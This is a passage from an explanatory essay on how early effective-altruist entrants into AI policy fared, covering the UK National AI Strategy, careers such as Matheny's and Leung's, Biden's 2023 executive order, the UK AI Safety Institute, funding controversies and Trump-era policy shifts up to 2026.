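By then the government had two bodies that worked on AI, both created after Brundage's guide came out. The Office for AI, which the business and digital departments ran together, mostly tried to help the AI industry grow and other businesses use the technology. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) studied what rules and safeguards AI might need. In 2021 it was working on ways for outsiders to check whether AI systems were safe and fair. Newcomers worried about catastrophe would probably have found the CDEI's work closer to their interests.

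The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published that September, gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating work on long-term risk. Most of the strategy is about growth, and it aims to make Britain a "global AI superpower". But near the end, it says that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI that doesn't do what people want. It made several promises:

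- Within six months, the government would set up teams to look ahead and make officials more aware of AI safety.
- The Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise.
- The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly.
- Over a year or more, it would work with defence and security agencies and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes.

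Five years earlier, the White House had thought AI this capable was very unlikely within 20 years. It was therefore a change for a major government to name this risk in an official strategy, more than a year before ChatGPT. The strategy committed officials only to assess, monitor and discuss the problem, and required nothing of AI companies. The section on risk fills about one page of more than 60 and was not central to the strategy.

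It is unclear how much effective altruists influenced that page. The strategy gives most of the credit to the AI Council, a group of experts from business, universities and the public sector, which had called for a national strategy in January 2021. CMS Law-Now's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a law firm's summary, says a House of Lords committee report in late 2020 also foreshadowed it. The University of Birmingham traced the strategy's origins to a 2017 report on growing the AI industry. These accounts help explain why Britain had a strategy, but not why the strategy mentioned AI that might escape human control.

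*Future Proof* could plausibly have influenced that part of the strategy. It came out less than four months earlier, and its authors had contacts in government. The promise to monitor AI progress also resembles a proposal Whittlestone and Clark made the same year. But the strategy doesn't identify who suggested the passage, and officials could have picked up the same ideas from DeepMind, academics or their own reading.

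### Could Britain influence AI?

The sceptical view was that British policy wouldn't matter much, however good it was. DeepMind was in London, but Google had bought it in 2014, so an American company had the final say over its money and products. Davies (2024), in *A Lost Decade*, points out that the British government made no formal statement about the sale, and that DeepMind came up only once in parliamentary debates that year. Britain ranked third for private investment in AI companies in 2020, behind the United States and China, the two countries most likely to race each other.

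This was still a worry in 2026, when Coleman and Lawrence argued in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Britain couldn't decide its own course on AI without leverage over the technology. By then the prime minister had disbanded the science and technology department and set up an AI taskforce. Such reorganisations are another reason for an official to have general skills, since a specialist's team may be disbanded during their career.

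One reply is that Britain has researchers whom other countries need. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in March 2025 that Britain should use its universities and talent to influence how people deploy AI around the world, as Sandle reported for Reuters. Hassabis had an interest in saying so, because Google was announcing new services for Britain the same day. But expertise can give a government influence without control of the AI companies. By then, Britain had already used its expertise to staff an AI Safety Institute that tested the companies' models.

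The other reply concerns the choice that individuals faced. *Working in Parliament* suggested that where people come from probably settles 99% of the decision about which country's politics to enter. Even if a senior British post had only a tenth of the influence over AI of a similar American one, a British citizen with a 10% chance of getting the British post and no chance of getting the American one should still prefer Britain. The sceptical view is a stronger argument for a policy job at DeepMind, which was also in London and closer to the technology.

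Citizens of EU countries could also consider Brussels. Langosco (2019), in *AI policy careers in the EU*, argued that other countries often follow European standards, and that two or three fairly junior officials at the European Commission might draft a given law. But staff had little say over where the Commission promoted them, and could spend years on an unrelated area such as fisheries. It was also easier to move from a national government to Brussels than the reverse, so Langosco leaned, with little confidence, towards starting in a national government. Aird (2022), in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, thought the EU was probably already getting enough attention from people in AI governance. The AI Act has since strengthened the case for Brussels, because its rules for the most capable models also apply to American companies that sell them in Europe.

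## Did the early entrants reach positions that mattered?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five and a half years after Brundage's guide came out. Within a year, President Biden had signed his executive order on AI and Britain had opened an AI Safety Institute. People from the field's early years had some part in both. But most of the best-known were already established in 2017 or were giving the career advice themselves, so their careers are weak evidence of how well the advice worked for readers.

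### Seven careers

Jason Matheny had run an intelligence research agency before he founded CSET. He held senior White House jobs between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He became head of the think tank RAND in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). He had therefore left government about five months before ChatGPT came out, though he could still advise the officials he had worked with.

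While at the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan, who had come to AI from academic work on cybersecurity, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, four months before the executive order. His interviewer at CSIS (2024) credited him with leading many of the administration's AI initiatives from the office of the White House chief of staff. His rise fits the advice to work with someone who is moving up quickly, but he was already an expert when Matheny recruited him.

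Helen Toner reached one of the most powerful positions open to anyone in the field when she joined OpenAI's board in 2021, while working at CSET. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but couldn't sustain its decision. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, including Toner. CSET made her its interim executive director in September 2025.

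Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 and stayed for more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credited his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first several system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. He left in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for the AI it was trying to build. Dafoe, who had moved to DeepMind in 2021, chose to stay in industry.

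In May 2022 Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. A political committee funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, spent more than $10 million to support him. He came second, with less than a fifth of the vote. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and the connection embarrassed the whole movement.

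Jade Leung is the best example of an early entrant who reached senior positions. She was a doctoral student when she commented on Flynn's 2017 post. GovAI's *Jade Leung* records that she then helped found and lead GovAI, ran the governance team at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British institute. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, reporting directly to him, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

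| Person | Position in 2017 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Director of IARPA | White House, 2021–22, then head of RAND |
| Buchanan | Cybersecurity researcher | White House special adviser on AI from 2023 |
| Toner | Staff member at Open Philanthropy | OpenAI board until 2023, interim head of CSET from 2025 |
| Dafoe | Assistant professor at Yale | DeepMind from 2021 |
| Brundage | Researcher at FHI | OpenAI, 2018–24 |
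| Flynn | Manager at FHI | Lost a congressional primary in 2022 |
| Leung | Doctoral student | Adviser to the British prime minister from 2025 |

Leung is the only one of the seven who was still a student in 2017. She reached the prime minister's office in about eight years, roughly half the time 80,000 Hours had estimated for reaching the senior civil service from a graduate scheme. Her route was through research and a company, which 80,000 Hours had described as a possible but extremely competitive shortcut. She knew the people who wrote the advice, so even she isn't a typical reader of it.

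### Who is missing from the list

Asking only famous people how they got there makes a risky career look safer than it is, because it leaves out most of the people who tried and failed. This is survivorship bias. To calculate a success rate, one has to count the failures too.

Suppose ten early entrants had real influence over AI policy by the end of 2023. If 60 people had tried, the success rate would be 17%, well above the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for reaching a senior post. If 200 had tried, it would be 5%, and if 1,000 had, it would be 1%. Ten successes are therefore consistent with either very good or rather poor advice, depending on how many people tried.

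Sam Clarke guessed that about 60 people were working on AI governance for longtermist reasons in 2022. That count leaves out people who tried to enter the field and failed, or who entered and later left. GovAI alone turned down more than 245 applicants for its first fellowship in 2019. Some of them may have found other jobs in the field, and others probably gave up.

80,000 Hours' points system contained a testable forecast that people in junior policy roles had a one-in-ten chance of getting a 100-point job. If that was right, about five of every 50 should eventually have reached one. A fair test would have to follow all 50, including those who moved into consulting or stopped replying to surveys.

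Fellowships are easier to judge because everyone in a class starts at the same time. Open Philanthropy's first technology fellows started a few months before ChatGPT came out. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that by October 2023 the programme's successor, Horizon, had fellows in the offices of three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. Others were at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two important congressional committees.

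These placements are much better than chance would produce, and the fellows got them without ten years of promotions. But working in an important office doesn't guarantee influence. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had only limited involvement in AI policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science funding, and the committee then hired that person full-time. By the end of 2024, Congress hadn't passed a general law on advanced AI, so whatever the fellows contributed to such bills had yet to take effect.

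The path went badly for one philosophy graduate in Canada who had received some career coaching from 80,000 Hours. After five years as a software developer, and several years of worrying about AI, they took a master's in international affairs. They wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for an AI crisis, taught themselves machine learning and did a government internship. They sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks. They then applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, including ones advertised only internally, and applied to outside organisations with vacancies. They got no interviews, and gave up about a year after the internship ended.

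The guides recommended much of this, and officials and researchers kept telling the applicant that they sounded qualified. In hindsight, the applicant thought that Canada had few such jobs and that employers had preferred people who had already worked in AI governance or in government. The applicant started the master's only after ChatGPT's release, so their experience doesn't test the case for entering early. It does show that encouragement from experts can mislead, because an expert who admires someone's background may have no job to offer.

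### The executive order of October 2023

Buchanan, whose job was to advise the president on AI, is the first link between the early entrants and Biden's order. The evidence about RAND is more disputed.

The fullest statement of the case comes from an opponent, Ted Cruz, in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, on safety, which contained the reporting rule. He also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate that September.

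The official was Jeff Alstott, who had worked in the White House at the same time as Matheny. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. It later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*). The accounts differ on how much RAND helped, but both can be true if Matheny left the work to his staff.

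The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence than they look. Alstott testified about six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with the text, he might have been recommending measures he knew the White House was considering. Officials might also have chosen the same ones without him, since several research groups were proposing them.

The order left out RAND's idea of licensing advanced AI. In April 2023 Alstott had circulated a licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and Matheny had publicly recommended licensing too. The order required companies to report to the government, but they didn't need its permission to train a model. If the early entrants had controlled the policy, they would probably have required more of companies.

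The Biden administration would almost certainly have issued an executive order without the early entrants. It had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and the order covered far more than catastrophic risk. Pirate Wires, a publication critical of Biden's approach, cites a Brookings finding that it was the longest executive order ever. The early entrants could more plausibly have changed the reporting rule and the details of the safety section.

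The value of their work on the rule depends on how likely the rule was anyway and how long it lasted. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule had a 40% chance of getting into the order without them and an 80% chance with them. Trump ended the rule after 15 months, so they would deserve credit for 0.4 × 15 = 6 months of reporting. That is a small result for years of preparation, especially since no known model had crossed the threshold by then. But California later used the same threshold in its own law, so some of the work outlasted the order.

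If RAND's help did matter, that supports Dafoe's view that research is valuable mainly for the experts it produces. The White House had reason to trust Matheny and Alstott because both had recently worked there, and it might not have replied to a stranger with the same six recommendations.

### The UK AI Safety Institute

The British case involves different people. In March 2023, the government's white paper on AI barely discussed the risk to humanity's survival. Two months later, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and surprised them by asking about the dangers of AI and why they had signed a declaration that put it in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. They agreed to let a government task force test their models before release, and that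 November Sunak made the task force permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

The people closest to the decision hadn't followed the route that 80,000 Hours described. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who already knew the heads of the AI companies, helped design the task force, according to TIME. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. The Oxford Martin School credits Henry de Zoete, a former political adviser in the education department, with leading the work to set up the institute. Clifford did know the movement, though, and told one of its conferences in June 2023 that people who cared about AI safety should explore joining the government.

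The strongest evidence for a technical entrant concerns Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral student who became a government policy adviser. When he left in August 2024, Hogarth said he "did an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), and Clifford gave him more credit than almost anyone for the government's progress on AI. Farewell messages tend to be generous, but both had seen his work. Rajkumar, who spent two years in the civil service, had made much the same move from machine learning into policy that Brundage found so exciting in 2017. This does not show whether any career guide persuaded him to make it.

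Jess Whittlestone and her colleagues at CLTR also had access. They presented *Frontier AI Regulation* to the prime minister's advisers, and the technology department arranged to borrow her one day a week in the run-up to its international AI safety summit that November. The paper could have influenced the summit, which concentrated on frontier AI, but it can't be why the task force was created, because it came out in July, after Sunak had secured the promise to test models.

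Effective altruist money may have mattered more here than effective altruist careers. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the declaration that worried Sunak, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. The declaration was public advocacy, and Brundage had thought that should mostly wait until researchers had better proposals.

Britain would probably have responded to ChatGPT in any case. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment". Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought circumstances had changed more than the lobbying had improved. Belfield's colleagues had petitioned the government for years before then, with less success.

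It is less certain that Britain would otherwise have built a laboratory to test for catastrophic risks. The task force was originally meant to develop the country's own AI capability, and safety became more prominent after Hogarth arrived. The United States announced a similar institute at the same time but gave it about a tenth of the money. A few people with unusual views and good access to Sunak may therefore have decided what kind of body Britain got.

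The institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three leading ones before launch. It could neither certify that a model was safe nor force a company to cooperate. Early on, officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They dropped the request when the companies refused, and later admitted privately that asking had been a mistake. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Leung is its vice-chair. The British field now has a large employer inside government, which it lacked in 2017.

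### Criticism of a single funder

In October 2023, Politico's article on Horizon made Open Philanthropy's support for congressional fellows widely known. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

The first was about conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues their funder has an interest in. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that appeared to be independent.

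The second complaint was that the fellows would push Congress towards the wrong rules. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. He is right about start-ups that stay small, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would still need a licence, and might find it harder to get than OpenAI would.

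Levine also said it was misguided to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. One fact in their favour is that the network was promoting licensing, which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed that June because it looked like "picking winners".

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, hoped that Congress would one day have enough permanent experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. He said Horizon didn't promote particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to chosen offices. But in a 2022 document about the programme, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity". Horizon's later web page left out the reference to shared interests.

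That December, Politico reported that some RAND employees worried the organisation had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Brendan Bordelon, who reported both stories, in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon thought that so much money discouraged think tank staff from criticising the focus on extinction, even though the grants came with few conditions. He also said that even critics believed most of the people involved were sincere.

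RAND replied that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Such rules can stop a donor from changing a report, but a researcher at another think tank might still keep quiet because their employer hopes for a grant. It is very hard to establish how often this happened, because the people affected would have said nothing.

Some of the later accusations were weaker. The Washington Examiner obtained records of Buchanan's move from Georgetown to the White House, which he made under a law that lets agencies borrow outside experts. Georgetown kept paying him, but the federal government reimbursed it for his salary every month. By contrast, the nonprofit Horizon paid its fellows itself. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

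The critics' best argument was for openness, because a senator who knows who pays for a fellow's advice can discount it, whether or not the fellow is sincere. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. By then the arguments had been in the news for two years, and the government had changed.

### The reversal after January 2025

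President Trump revoked Biden's order within days of taking office. Political appointees like Buchanan lost their jobs with the change of president, as the career guides had warned. Pirate Wires looked into 35 former Biden AI policy staffers and found that most of the prominent ones had gone to universities and think tanks. They kept their expertise and many of their contacts, but had much less access to decision-makers.

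Links to effective altruism had also become a political liability, and the movement's published career advice was easy for opponents to quote. In September 2025, Fox News quoted a 2017 talk to an effective altruist audience in which Matheny called government jobs "low-hanging fruit" and said even fairly junior ones could carry great influence. A former defence official presented the talk as a plan to infiltrate the government. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

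Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, attacked the movement's funding too. Fortune (2025) reported the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work supported scientific and technological progress. The hostility of the people doing the hiring probably mattered more than the amount of funding to an early entrant hoping for a political appointment.

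Yet the administration's policy began to change in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the alarm this caused and reported that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette".

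Trump postponed a planned executive order on AI on 21 May. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken to him in the previous day or so, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed an order. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) explains that it expanded the government's engagement with developers of advanced models before release.

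This is a problem for the idea that who holds office is decisive. An administration hostile to effective altruists moved towards some of the measures effective altruists had supported, after a model's capabilities became clear. But the officials involved had spent a year opposing such measures, and a few phone calls nearly stopped the move. People who had prepared for this might have had a better order ready sooner, though they might also have found that nobody in that White House would listen to them.

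Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks had left for an outside advisory council earlier that year and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. But a colleague who shared their aims, including blocking state AI laws, was continuing their work, so the departures didn't necessarily create openings for their opponents.

The November 2026 congressional midterms didn't affect Trump's term, which runs until January 2029, so a former Biden appointee who wants to return to the White House will have to wait at least that long. Congressional staff who lost influence when their party lost its majority can regain it sooner, but until 2029 any AI law they help write will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.
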